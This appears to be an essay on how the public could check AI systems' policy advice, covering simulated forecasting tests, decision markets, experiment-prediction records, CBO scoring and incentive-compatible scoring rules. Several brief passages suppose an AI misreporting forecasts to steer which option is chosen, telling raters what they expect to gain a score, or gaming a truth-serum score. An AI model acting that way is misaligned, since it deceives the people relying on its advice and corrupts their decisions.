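The institute is using the strategy game Freeciv to measure causal forecasting. Players in the game build cities, develop technologies and fight wars, and anyone can reload a saved game and play it again. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, describe a test that works like this:

1. Several computer-controlled civilisations play to turn 60.
2. Forecasters read a report on the game so far, with about 300 lines of text and six maps.
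3. The tester copies the saved game and makes one change, such as giving a civilisation 500 gold or turning it into a republic.
4. Forecasters learn about the change and predict what will happen, for example how many cities the civilisation will have on turn 240.
5. The tester continues the game from the altered copy and scores the forecasts.

In pilot runs, all nine models made better forecasts of the altered games when given information about the change. The average improvements were small, between 0.013 and 0.062, presumably on the Brier scale.

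The change to a republic seems to have made forecasting much harder. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 without the change and 0.360 with it, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always forecasting 50%. It scored 0.165 with an added condition that changed nothing, so the wording alone was not the problem. The model may have adjusted its forecasts in the right direction but by far too little, which would fit both results.

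Each version of the game was played only once in these runs, so luck could explain some of the difference between the original and the altered copy. Lee and colleagues suggest replaying the same position many times with different random numbers. Testers could then score a forecast against something close to the true probability, which is impossible with real events.

So far the test can't show whether AI is better than people at this. Only ten people took part in the human pilot, and their combined forecasts were no better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers.

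It is also unclear how well success in a game predicts success on political questions. Models that did well in Freeciv tended to do well on ForecastBench's dataset questions, but the correlation was only 0.43. Alexander argues that even if the game is easier to forecast than the real world, the gap between ordinary and causal forecasts might be similar in both. One reason for doubt is that programmers wrote Freeciv's rules and anyone can read them, whereas economists still argue about how an economy works.

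### Betting on decisions

In *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson proposes using betting markets to choose policies, a system he calls futarchy. Voters would say what they want, elected representatives would oversee the measurement of national welfare, and speculators would bet on which policies would increase it. To decide whether to raise the minimum wage, for example, people could bet on future welfare in two markets, one where bets count only if the rise passes and one where they count only if it doesn't. The government would choose the option with the higher price, and bets in the other market would be refunded.

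An AI system could trade in these markets, and its profits would be a public record of its judgment on policy. But the markets reward accurate conditional forecasts, which may not show what effect a policy would have. The blogger Dynomight makes this objection in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. Suppose people bet on the risk of nuclear war if the US president orders a no-fly zone over Ukraine. They will consider the danger of the no-fly zone, but also what the order would reveal about the president's mood and the other risks he might take.

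Dynomight illustrates the problem with two coins. Coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B either always lands heads or always lands tails, and there is a 59% chance that it is the heads coin. Each coin has a contract that pays $1 for heads. The market's operator will flip only the coin whose contract has the higher price and refund bets on the other.

Coin A is the better choice. But if traders will learn the truth about coin B before the market closes, a bet on B is almost risk-free. If B always lands heads, its price will rise, the market will flip it and the bet will win. If B always lands tails, its price will fall and the trader will get a refund. Traders can therefore reasonably pay much more than 59 cents for it. When Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market, traders bid coin B far above coin A.

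In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson replies that this bias arises only if new information arrives after traders set a price and before somebody makes the decision. Prices in the coin market were right by the time it closed, because traders had learned the truth. Hanson thinks governments could usually avoid the problem by announcing when they will decide, letting officials with inside knowledge trade beforehand, and including "wait" among the options.

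*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that the bias can arise even if the market makes the decision and traders get no new information from outside. Its example is a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a bronze bull in Times Square. Traders might believe that a market would approve something so wasteful only if the economy were strong. They would then expect higher welfare if the bull were approved, and their bids would get it approved. A bailout could be rejected because traders would take its approval as a sign of crisis. The argument depends on traders sharing these beliefs, and there is little evidence from real markets that they would.

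A common remedy is to make some decisions at random, since a random decision gives no information about the economy or the president's mood. Hanson suggests in *Decision Selection Bias* that a government could randomly reject 5% of the changes it would otherwise accept. That should do less harm than randomly adopting changes it would otherwise reject.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* replies that deciding 5% of cases by coin toss would remove only 5% of the link between approval and the state of the economy. The market could instead pay out only on the random cases and refund all other bets, but then its prices would be cheap to manipulate. If 1% of decisions were random, a contractor could bid up the price of its own proposal and risk losing its money only 0.5% of the time.

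However, the decision must involve some randomness if the adviser's reward depends on what happens afterwards. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) prove in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* that honest forecasts are guaranteed to earn an adviser the highest expected reward only if every option has some chance of being chosen.

In their example, a company will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever seems more likely to make a profit. The current forecast is a 2/3 chance for solar and 2/5 for wind. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a 1/3 chance. The company will pay the expert for improving the forecast of whichever investment it makes.

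If the expert is honest, the company invests in wind and pays nothing, because the expert hasn't changed the forecast for wind. But the expert can claim that wind has no chance. The company then invests in solar, and the expert expects a reward of 2/9 for correcting the forecast for solar. The company has made the worse investment and will never find out that the expert lied about wind. An AI system would have the same incentive if people rewarded it only for accurate forecasts about the policies they adopted.

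The company can remove this incentive by sometimes making the investment that looks worse and giving the score more weight when it does. The score for an option with a 1% chance of being chosen would have to count 100 times as much as the score for an option that is certain to be chosen. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) warns that such small probabilities make the rewards highly variable and can lead to large losses.

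### Predicting the results of experiments

Testers can also ask AI systems about policies that economists have already studied. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) presents 40 cases and asks models what would have happened without each policy. The correct answers come from published research, which may be in a model's training data, and a layperson who distrusts economists has little reason to accept them.

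A better check is to predict the results of a randomised trial before they are published. In a trial of job training, for example, a lottery decides who gets a place. The winners and losers differ only by chance, so the difference in their later earnings estimates the training's effect. A prediction of that difference is a causal forecast that people can score.

Human forecasters have some skill at this. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. The Social Science Prediction Platform, which collected the forecasts, reports that they came from more than 4,700 people. On average, people expected larger effects than the researchers found, but their average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be large.

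Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the field being studied didn't help, and confident forecasters were less accurate than hesitant ones. Knowledge of the field and a confident manner would therefore have been poor criteria for a layperson choosing an adviser.

Language models have also been reasonably good at predicting the results of experiments for some time. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts for one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation with the actual effects was 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts, and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5.

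The best evidence on economic policy comes from Vivalt's *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026). Vivalt gave models the published plans of studies, nearly all of them randomised, and asked them to predict the size of each effect. The models had no internet access, and the results came out after the models' training data ended. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

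The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 of these questions, from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much an outcome normally varies). If weekly earnings had a standard deviation of $300, that would be an error of about $16. Guessing the average effect from the other papers gave a median error of 0.082 standard deviations.

Small errors are less impressive when most effects are small. A forecaster who always predicted no effect would have had a mean squared error of 0.040, while Astra's was 0.021. Astra's predictions therefore reduced the error by about half, or by just over a third if every question counts equally instead of every paper.

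The models also estimated their uncertainty fairly well. For five of the six models, the ranges meant to contain 80% of the results contained between 75% and 83%. Predictions with wider ranges tended to have larger errors, so a government could use the width of the ranges to decide which policies most need a trial.

This is the closest anyone has come to a track record of causal forecasts, but it doesn't show that AI is better than people at making them, because Vivalt compared the models with simple rules, not with human experts answering the same questions. The sample also favours studies with detailed plans and results that closely match them, and such studies may be easier to predict. Some of the questions have little to do with politics, such as one about how a pricing scheme would affect the chance that a shop visitor buys something.

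Other studies show that the models' accuracy can be uneven. GPT-4 chose the right outcome for about 78% of several hundred field experiments, but *Simulating Public Opinion* notes that it did worse on studies of gender and of non-Western countries. *The AI interviewer* describes a separate test on 154 psychology experiments, in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where the size of an effect depends on another factor. Policy makers often need to know about interactions, such as whether a higher minimum wage eliminates more jobs in poor towns than in rich cities.

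Accuracy also depends on how the models are used to make predictions. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) tested models that play the part of individual participants in vaccination trials. Without pilot data, the models' estimates of vaccination rates were off by up to 75 percentage points, and their predicted effects varied erratically in size and direction. Vivalt's models forecast the effect directly, which may be an easier task.

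### Policies that nobody can test on a sample

Governments can run trials of policies when they can apply them to some people or places and not others, as with job training, cash payments, tax reminders and new teaching methods. They can't run trials of a war, a constitution or a national interest rate, because these apply to the whole country at once.

Even when a trial is possible, its result may not hold once the policy covers everyone. If 100 people get help with job applications, they may find work by taking jobs that others would have got. Bruno Crépon and colleagues (2013) varied the share of young jobseekers who received help in different French towns, and found evidence that part of the benefit came at the expense of those who didn't receive it. A national programme would therefore raise employment less than a small trial suggests.

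An AI system could build a record by forecasting the results of increasingly large trials, first of individuals, then of towns, then of whole regions. If its forecasts stayed accurate as the trials grew, people would have more reason to trust it about a national policy. Galileo used the same strategy when he tested a telescope at the edge of what people could check for themselves. But job-training trials don't become more like a war as they grow, and governments can't randomise most of the highest-stakes decisions.

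### Following the advice and seeing what happens

A city or government agency could also follow an AI system's advice for a few years and let people judge the results. This would test the advice on the whole range of decisions a government makes, including ones too small or unusual for a trial.

One city's results would prove very little. Suppose unemployment falls from 6% to 5% while the city follows the system's advice. Unemployment may have fallen in other cities too, or the city may already have been unusually well run, which could be why it was willing to try the system.

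A lottery among cities that volunteer would solve the second problem, but it would need many cities. Suppose the advice lowers unemployment by half a percentage point, while other factors make changes in unemployment vary between cities with a standard deviation of one point. By the usual standards, the experiment would need about 63 cities that follow the advice and 63 that don't to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The cities in the comparison group would also need very good human advisers. Otherwise the experiment might show only that AI advice is better than what an ordinary city council gets.

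Voters who judge the results without such a comparison are likely to make mistakes. In *Are Voters Rational?* (2002), the economist Justin Wolfers found that voters in oil-producing US states tended to re-elect their governors when the oil price rose and remove them when it fell, although governors have almost no control over the price. If a city adopted an AI adviser just before a national boom, voters would probably credit the adviser for the city's growth.

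Good advice may also prevent harm that voters never see. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that Americans rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. Yet they estimated that a dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. An AI system that persuaded a city to strengthen its flood defences might get no credit, and might even be blamed for the cost.

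Some claims that voters are irrational have not held up well. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argued that shark attacks in New Jersey in 1916 cost President Woodrow Wilson votes in beach communities. Anthony Fowler and Andy Hall (2018) examined fatal shark attacks and presidential elections over more than a century and found little evidence that the attacks affect the elections.

But people make similar mistakes in experiments, where researchers know which judgment is right. Gregory Huber, Seth Hill and Gabriel Lenz (2012), in *Sources of Bias in Retrospective Decision Making*, had participants decide whether to keep or replace a computerised "allocator" that paid them. Participants gave too much weight to its recent payments and let the result of an unrelated lottery affect their decision.

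Better information can correct at least one of these mistakes. *Substituting the End for the Whole* (Healy and Lenz, 2014) found that voters want to judge presidents by economic growth over the whole term but rely on the election year because they know more about it. Participants who were given the figure for the whole term stopped giving extra weight to the last year. Cities that took part in a lottery could similarly publish the average change in unemployment in each group, and residents who distrusted the organisers could recalculate it from official statistics.

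## Policy analysis that the public can inspect

A voter who can't test an AI system's advice on a tax cut might at least ask to see its reasoning. In mathematics, seeing the reasoning can be enough. In November 2026 the Lean and Mathlib communities certified Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis by running it through checking programs, so nobody had to trust Claude. The closest equivalent in politics is published policy analysis. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a nonpartisan agency of about 270 people, is a leading producer of such analysis and estimates what proposed laws would cost the federal government.

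### How a bill gets a price

CBO publishes about a thousand cost estimates a year, known as scores. CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026) describes the process, which goes roughly like this:

1. Analysts start from the baseline, a ten-year projection of federal revenue and spending that generally assumes current laws will stay in place.
2. They read the bill as written and work out how government agencies would carry it out.
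3. They estimate how people would respond, for example how many would claim a new benefit. A conventional estimate holds the size of the economy fixed. Congress can also ask for a dynamic estimate, which includes effects on the whole economy.
4. For most tax changes, CBO uses figures from another congressional body, the Joint Committee on Taxation.
5. The score is the difference between the budget with the bill and the baseline, usually over five or ten years. CBO gives a single figure near the middle of the likely outcomes.
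6. CBO posts the score on its website, with an explanation of how it got there.

A layperson can follow some of these estimates. *CBO Explains Common Sources of Uncertainty in Cost Estimates for Legislation* (2025) gives the example of a bill to reimburse communities for dealing with hazardous material spills. CBO expected about 80 spills a year at an average of $230,000 each, or about $18 million a year. A reader who expects 160 spills a year can double that total.

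Other assumptions are harder to judge. One bill would have given members of the armed forces more time to decide whether to pay into an education benefit. CBO estimated from limited information that 75% would pay.

### How accurate the estimates are

CBO compares its baseline with the actual budget every year. In *The Accuracy of CBO's Budget Projections for Fiscal Year 2025*, CBO (2026) reports that its June 2024 projection for 2025, adjusted for later laws, was too low by 6% for revenue and 2% for spending. The average errors since the 1980s are about 6% for revenue and 3% for spending.

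Tariffs account for over a third of the revenue error. Customs duties, including tariffs, brought in $195 billion instead of the projected $76 billion because the government raised tariffs after CBO had finished its projection. CBO doesn't try to predict such policy changes, so its headline error combines poor forecasts with the effects of events it deliberately left out.

These figures test the baseline. A score is much harder to test, because it is a causal forecast, and nobody can observe the budget as it would have been without the law. Elmendorf (2013), in *The Accuracy of CBO’s Budget Projections*, adds that Congress never enacts most of the proposals CBO scores. Elmendorf, who was then CBO's director, lists a few exceptions in which the effects of one law were easy to identify:

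| Law or programme | Original estimate | Actual result compared with the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare drug benefit, costs to 2013 | $552 billion | 35% lower |
| 2009 stimulus, spending to 2012 | $519 billion | 7% higher |
| Emergency unemployment benefits, to 2012 | $199 billion | 5% higher |
| Sales of radio spectrum, 1997 law | $25 billion | about a third lower |
| Sales of radio spectrum, 2005 law | $25 billion | about 30% higher |

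Five laws are far too few for a track record, and these five are unusual because their money was easy to trace. A more typical case is the 2022 law that gave the tax authorities more money to pursue people who hadn't paid. CBO expected it to raise $7.1 billion by 2024, and a congressman complained that it had raised only $1.3 billion. CBO's *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026) states that the smaller figure covered only certain initiatives and that the tax authorities had never tracked the total, so neither CBO nor the congressman could show how far off the estimate was. The National Taxpayers Union, a campaign group, supports a bill that would require regular reviews of what major laws actually cost.

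### Why both parties use the scores

The standing of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) can't depend on its forecasts being better than everyone else's. CBO (2024) reviewed its deficit projections since 1984 and found that its near-term errors were similar to the administration's.

One reason the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) is accepted is that Congress doesn't want to depend on the president's officials, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *A Short Primer on the Congressional Budget Office*. Either party may soon face a president from the other and want its own figures. House and Senate leaders jointly appoint CBO's director, and the agency measures all bills against the same baseline. It makes no recommendations, on the grounds that policy choices "inevitably involve value judgments". Its scores are only advisory, so lawmakers can accept a score and still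 vote for the bill.

An AI system could have the same kind of standing without being superhuman, but only if Congress found a single set of figures useful and neither party could control how the system produced them.

### How much outsiders can reproduce

CBO puts some of its models on GitHub, a website for sharing computer code. *Transparency at CBO* (CBO, 2026) reports 25 collections of files there, including code for ten models it released that February. Other researchers use this material. For example, the Yale Budget Lab used the published code for CBO's model of taxes on capital to build its own open model.

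*A Good Start*, by critics who have pressed CBO to publish more, welcomes the new releases but notes that outsiders still cannot trace an estimate from these parts to a final score. According to the paper, the Joint Committee on Taxation, whose figures can decide whether a tax bill passes, remains a black box.

CBO uses individual tax and health records that it cannot legally disclose, and it says that people could work backwards from some of its models to the confidential data. It concedes that outsiders often cannot fully replicate its estimates. A proposed law, described in Legilist's *CBO Show Your Work Act*, would require CBO to publish enough detail for outsiders to repeat its estimates, with separate rules for confidential data.

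### The same bill on two baselines

Even a fully reproducible score depends on a choice of baseline. Suppose a tax cut that costs $40 billion a year is about to expire, and a bill would make it permanent. Analysts would score the bill at $400 billion over ten years against a baseline in which the cut expires, but at zero against one in which it continues. The government will collect the same taxes and owe the same debt whichever baseline the analysts use.

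The choice of baseline changed the apparent cost of a 2025 US tax bill by almost $4 trillion. Many of the tax cuts Congress had passed in 2017 were due to expire at the end of the year, and the bill extended them. CBO's usual baseline follows current law, under which the cuts would expire. A budget resolution let the Republican chairman of the Senate Budget Committee instead use a "current policy" baseline, which treated 26 provisions of the 2017 law as already extended (CBO 2025).

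CBO published scores on both baselines, one day apart. CBO's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (2025) gives the figures for the tax section, and Bloomberg Government's *Tax Bill Would Add $3.3 Trillion to US Deficits, CBO Says* (2025) gives those for the whole bill.

| Effect on deficits, 2025–2034 | Current-law baseline | Current-policy baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Section containing the tax cuts | Adds nearly $3.5 trillion | Reduces by $0.3 trillion |
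| Whole Senate bill | Adds nearly $3.3 trillion | Reduces by $0.5 trillion |

The two scores were based on the same estimates of how taxpayers would behave and how much money the government would collect under the bill. The choice of baseline still mattered because the Senate was using a procedure that lets a bill pass by simple majority but restricts measures that increase deficits in later years. The tax section increased those deficits when measured against the current-law baseline, but not when measured against the other one.

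Both sides had reasonable arguments. The National Taxpayers Union argues that a current-policy baseline would make budget projections much more accurate, which is plausible if Congress usually extends tax cuts that are about to expire. CBO's normal baseline also departs from current law. For example, Congress requires CBO to assume that food aid will continue after its legal authority runs out and that Social Security will pay full pensions after its trust fund is empty. In January 2025, such assumptions added $3.1 trillion to ten years of projected deficits. Supporters of the tax bill could fairly ask why the baseline assumes that food aid will continue but not that tax cuts will.

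The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Senate Proposes $4.2 Trillion of Tax Cuts* calls the current-policy baseline an "egregious budget gimmick" because it assumes that the old tax cuts continue but the new ones expire on schedule. Lawmakers could then pass a four-year tax cut, count only four years of cost, and later extend it at no recorded cost. The Daily Caller News Foundation reports that White House economists assumed new tax breaks for tips and overtime would end in 2028. It also reports one estimate that making them permanent would add $1.5 trillion to deficits.

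A perfect forecaster could not have settled this dispute, because it would have given both answers, depending on the assumption. But the open process did help, because anyone who read both scores could see which assumption separated them, and voters can have an opinion about that assumption without knowing economics.

### How much evidence is enough

Philosophers of science have argued that value choices also enter parts of an analysis that look purely factual, where they are much harder to see. Richard Rudner made the classic argument in 1953. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, concluding that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient requires stronger evidence than concluding that a batch of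 belt buckles isn't defective.

The same idea can be put as a formula. If A is the cost of accepting a false hypothesis and R is the cost of rejecting a true one, it is worth accepting the hypothesis only if its probability is above

A / (A + R)

The threshold is 99% if wrongly declaring the drug safe is 99 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, and 50% if the two mistakes about the buckles are equally bad.

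The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists needn't accept any hypothesis, because they can report a probability and leave the decision to others. This suits AI forecasters, which already give probabilities. A system could report a 30% chance that a $15 minimum wage would eliminate more than 5,000 jobs and let voters decide whether that is too risky.

Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that this doesn't remove the problem, because scientists also make such choices while producing the evidence. In one of her examples, pathologists examined slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical, and disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Whether someone counts the borderline slides as cancer depends on whether they mainly fear missing a danger or causing a needless ban. Any probability calculated from the slides depends on those decisions.

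CBO makes similar choices. When the government has formally proposed a rule but not adopted it, CBO typically includes 50% of the rule's expected effect in the baseline. CBO also chooses a middle estimate, which treats overestimates and underestimates as about equally bad. A lawmaker who worries more about debt might prefer a cost estimate with only a 20% chance of being too low. These two choices are easy to state in a published method, but an economist cleaning a large dataset may make hundreds of smaller ones without noticing.

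### Many analysts, one dataset

Researchers have measured how much such choices matter by giving the same data to many teams. Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in that direction and nine did not. Estimates of darker-skinned players' odds of getting a red card ranged from slightly lower than lighter-skinned players' odds to nearly three times as high.

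Nate Breznau and colleagues (2022) chose a more political question, whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and unemployment benefits. They gave 73 teams the same survey data. The teams produced more than 1,200 estimates, of which about a quarter were significantly negative, about 17% were significantly positive, and the rest were not significantly different from zero. The organisers recorded every decision they could identify in each analysis, but those decisions left more than 95% of the variation in the results unexplained.

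If a layperson had seen only one of these analyses, with its data and code, an expert could have correctly confirmed that it was competent. Another equally competent team might still have reached the opposite conclusion. Open code therefore does little to show that an answer is correct unless people also know what other reasonable analysts would have found.

### When the analysts are AI systems

AI systems also disagree when they analyse the same data. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that one model with the same settings could produce different analyses on different runs, and recommended running each task many times with models from at least two companies. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) repeated an earlier study of human research teams, using AI analysts instead. The AI analysts didn't settle on one best method, and criticism from AI reviewers didn't remove their disagreement.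 Where they converged, they seemed to be copying examples of good papers rather than responding to the criticism.

People can also steer the results. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), a separate AI auditor rejected analyses with clear methodological errors. Changing the model, or the kind of researcher it was told to be, still shifted the conclusions of the analyses that passed. Someone who wanted a particular answer could keep changing these settings until an analysis supported that answer and passed the audit.

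*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) gives some reassurance on Breznau's subject. It compared human teams with two AI coding systems, Claude Code and Codex, run 20 times on a question about immigration and social policy. Telling the systems to act as researchers opposed to immigration changed their methods but not their overall estimates or verdicts, whereas the biased human analysts in the same data had shifted their estimates. The systems were more vulnerable at the last step, where a rule turns many estimates into one conclusion. Rudner's argument applies directly to that step because the rule sets how much evidence is enough.

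AI has so far played a smaller part at CBO. The agency told Congress in January 2026 that its staff use AI to write code, summarise draft laws and document their work. Two congressmen had asked about an AI platform that would give lawmakers quick, informal estimates. CBO said it hadn't yet considered building one, and that it would need more skilled staff and safeguards for confidential data.

### What an AI-generated model could offer

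Suppose an AI system writes a program that predicts how a minimum wage rise would affect jobs. People who call such a program "transparent" could mean several things:

| Feature | What it lets an outsider do | Could an AI-generated model offer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Open code | Read the program | Yes, easily |
| Reproducible output | Run it and get the same answer | Yes, if the data are public |
| Understandable reasoning | See why the answer comes out as it does | Only if the model is simple enough |
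| Contestable assumptions | Change an assumption and see how the answer changes | Yes, for assumptions that the program lists as inputs |

An AI-generated model's results could be easier to reproduce than CBO's. The AI system may write a different program every time someone asks, but the same program can give the same answer every time it runs. If the program also used only public data, anyone could repeat the calculation.

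Contestable assumptions are probably the most useful of these features for laypeople. Someone who can't read code can still move a slider from 3,000 lost jobs to 1,000, or switch between two baselines, and see whether the best policy changes. An AI system could run thousands of variants of an analysis, and if the $15 wage reduces employment in nearly all of them, the conclusion doesn't depend on one convenient choice. But the conclusion still wouldn't be nearly certain, because all the variants could use the same flawed data.

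Understandable reasoning is the hardest feature to combine with superhuman ability. If the system's advantage comes from noticing patterns that people can't follow, a simple program will leave some of them out. People also can't tell from the program whether the system was right to choose that model over the alternatives. An economist might find every assumption reasonable, as they might in most of the analyses in the many-team studies. Evidence that the system chooses models better than economists do would have to come from elsewhere, such as its record of predicting the results of trials.

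### Auditors who want to find mistakes

Most people will never read the code of a policy model, so they depend on experts to check it and again have to decide which experts to trust. An audit can still help them, but how much depends on how likely the auditor was to find and report a mistake. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model contains a serious error. If an auditor who would catch and report 80% of such errors reports none, the chance falls to about 17%. If the auditor is a friend of the developer and would report only 10% of them, it falls only to about 47%.

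Defenders of open models therefore suggest relying on rivals, as Carl Shulman does for AI systems. An opponent of the policy has a strong incentive to find and publicise errors, and a voter needs to know only that the opponent had full access. If a second auditor is equally good and misses different errors, and both report no serious error, the chance that one exists falls to about 4%.

US budget policy already works partly like this. During the 2025 dispute, the Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Senate-Passed Reconciliation Bill Budget, Economic, and Distributional Effects* (2025) gave an outside estimate of the bill using the current-law baseline and noted that the official estimates mixed two baselines.

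Rivals may also report errors that aren't there, and then laypeople have to choose between experts again. But some errors are plain enough for laypeople to check themselves. In 2013 Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, and two colleagues examined the spreadsheet behind an influential paper by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff. The paper had found that countries with very high public debt grew by −0.1% a year on average. A formula had left out five countries, which anyone could see by looking at the rows it covered. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the mistake.

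But the formula mistake accounted for only about 0.3 percentage points of the error that Herndon and colleagues claimed to have found. Their corrected average was 2.2%, and most of the difference came from which years to include and how to weight each country, where Reinhart and Rogoff defended their choices. Economists still disputed those choices after the audit, which settled only the smaller part of the difference that a layperson could check.

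The parties could agree on the question and the data beforehand and publish every run, so that no party could publish only the AI reanalysis it liked. If the left's analysts then estimated that a $15 minimum wage would eliminate between 1,000 and 3,500 jobs, and the right's between 2,000 and 5,000, a layperson would have good reason to take the overlap of 2,000 to 3,500 seriously. If a superhuman system had estimated 2,600, these analyses would support that figure as reasonable but give the layperson no reason to prefer it to 2,100 or 3,400.

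## Scoring judgments that have no known answer

Even when nobody can look up the right answer to a political question, researchers can score an answer by comparing it with other people's. If an AI system scored higher than any human, the score might show only that the system is very good at predicting what people think, though its developer might present it as proof of superior political judgment.

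### Paying for honest answers

Suppose a city wants parents to rate a new after-school programme, and pays each parent whose rating matches that of another parent chosen at random. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, explain why paying for agreement encourages people to lie, and propose a method called peer prediction. It scores a person's answer by its relation to other people's answers, and does not need a known correct answer.

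In their numerical example, applied to the city, the programme is equally likely to be good or poor. A good programme pleases 85% of parents and a poor one pleases 45%. A parent who dislikes the programme has some evidence that it is poor, but there is still a 54% chance that the next parent will like it. If the city pays parents when their answers match, this parent can expect to earn more by pretending to like it.

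Peer prediction removes that temptation:

1. The parent reports liking or disliking the programme.
2. The city turns the report into a forecast of another parent's answer. If the first parent reports liking the programme, the forecast is a 71% chance that the other parent likes it too. If the first parent reports disliking it, the forecast is 54%.
3. The city scores that forecast against the other parent's actual answer, for example with the Brier score, and pays more for a better score.

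The parent who dislikes the programme expects a Brier score of 0.25 for saying so and 0.28 for lying. Lower scores are better, so the parent does better by being honest. This holds only if the other parent is honest too. If everyone else praised the programme whatever they thought of it, praising it would give the best expected score. Miller and colleagues suggest choosing the comparison rater only after the ratings are in, to make collusion harder.

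The method works less well with people who know something about the other rater. Miller and colleagues discuss the economist Canice Prendergast's model of "yes-men", in which an employee has one impression of a business plan and another of how the boss will see it. If the boss's opinion determines the employee's score, no scoring rule can get the employee to report only the first impression, so the employee will report, at least partly, what the boss is likely to think. An AI system trained on millions of people's opinions would be in the same position, because it would know a lot about its raters and could use that knowledge to raise its score.

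### The Bayesian truth serum

To use peer prediction, the city needs a good estimate beforehand of how many parents like good and poor programmes. In 2004 Dražen Prelec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a method that doesn't need such estimates, called the Bayesian truth serum. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. Someone who gives answer k receives

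Score = ln(xₖ / ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ xⱼ ln(yⱼ / xⱼ)

Here xₖ is the share of people who gave answer k, and ȳₖ is the geometric average of the shares people predicted for it (which multiplies the predictions instead of adding them). The first part of the score rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. In the second part, yⱼ is the respondent's own prediction for each answer j, and the positive number α sets how much predictions count. This part is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

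Suppose 40% of respondents call a policy unjust, but on average they predicted that 30% would. In the first part of the formula, "unjust" scores ln(0.40/0.30) = 0.29. "Not unjust" scores ln(0.60/0.70) = −0.15, even though most respondents gave that answer.

Honest answers earn a higher expected score because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. Suppose everyone knows that either 40% or 20% of the public consider the policy unjust, with equal probability. Someone who considers it unjust should raise the chance of the higher figure to 67%, while someone who doesn't should lower it to 43%. The average prediction of the public's share will be about 30% either way, so each respondent can work out the expected score for each answer.

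| Answer | Score if 40% say "unjust" | Score if 20% say "unjust" | Expected score for someone who thinks it unjust | Expected score for someone who doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Unjust" | 0.29 | −0.41 | 0.06 | −0.11 |
| "Not unjust" | −0.15 | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.01 |

Each person expects a higher score for answering honestly, as long as the others do too. Prelec's proof also assumes that there are many respondents and that they all start with the same beliefs about how common each opinion might be. They must then revise those beliefs by Bayes' rule, and those who hold the same opinion must draw the same conclusion. Real voters rarely fit this description. Someone whose friends are all socialists will probably start with different beliefs about how common an opinion is than someone whose friends are all conservatives.

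The "truth" in the method's name means sincerity. In the example, everyone who answers "unjust" gets 0.29 for that answer, whether they have studied the policy for years or tossed a coin. An AI system that could predict both the poll results and people's guesses about them could pick the highest-scoring answer without considering the policy.

### Answers that are more popular than expected

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, later used the same pair of questions to look for correct answers. They proposed choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted.

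One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly said yes and expected nearly everyone to agree with them. The minority who said no probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg, but expected most people to get it wrong. Both groups therefore predicted more yes votes than there were, which made "no" the surprisingly popular answer.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions with known answers, about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote overall, with 48% fewer on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge. On the 290 questions where people also stated their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

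With the artworks, majority voting made the panel worse than its average member at recognising expensive works. An average art professional had about a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare and leaned towards a low price, so the vote counted this shared knowledge many times. Under the surprisingly popular rule, a high price needed only about 25% of the votes to win.

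The rule makes progress on the novice/expert problem because a layperson can use it without knowing who the experts are. PsyPost reports that Sebastian Seung, one of the rule's inventors, considers it democratic for that reason, but also "elitist" because it tries to find the people with expert knowledge.

Prelec and colleagues suggest applying the rule to questions nobody can verify, such as what would have happened under a different public policy. It might well help estimate how many jobs a minimum wage rise eliminates, if the people who understand the labour market also know that most others don't. Prelec and colleagues prove that with ideal respondents the rule selects the best answer given the evidence those respondents have, so the answer may be wrong if that evidence is misleading.

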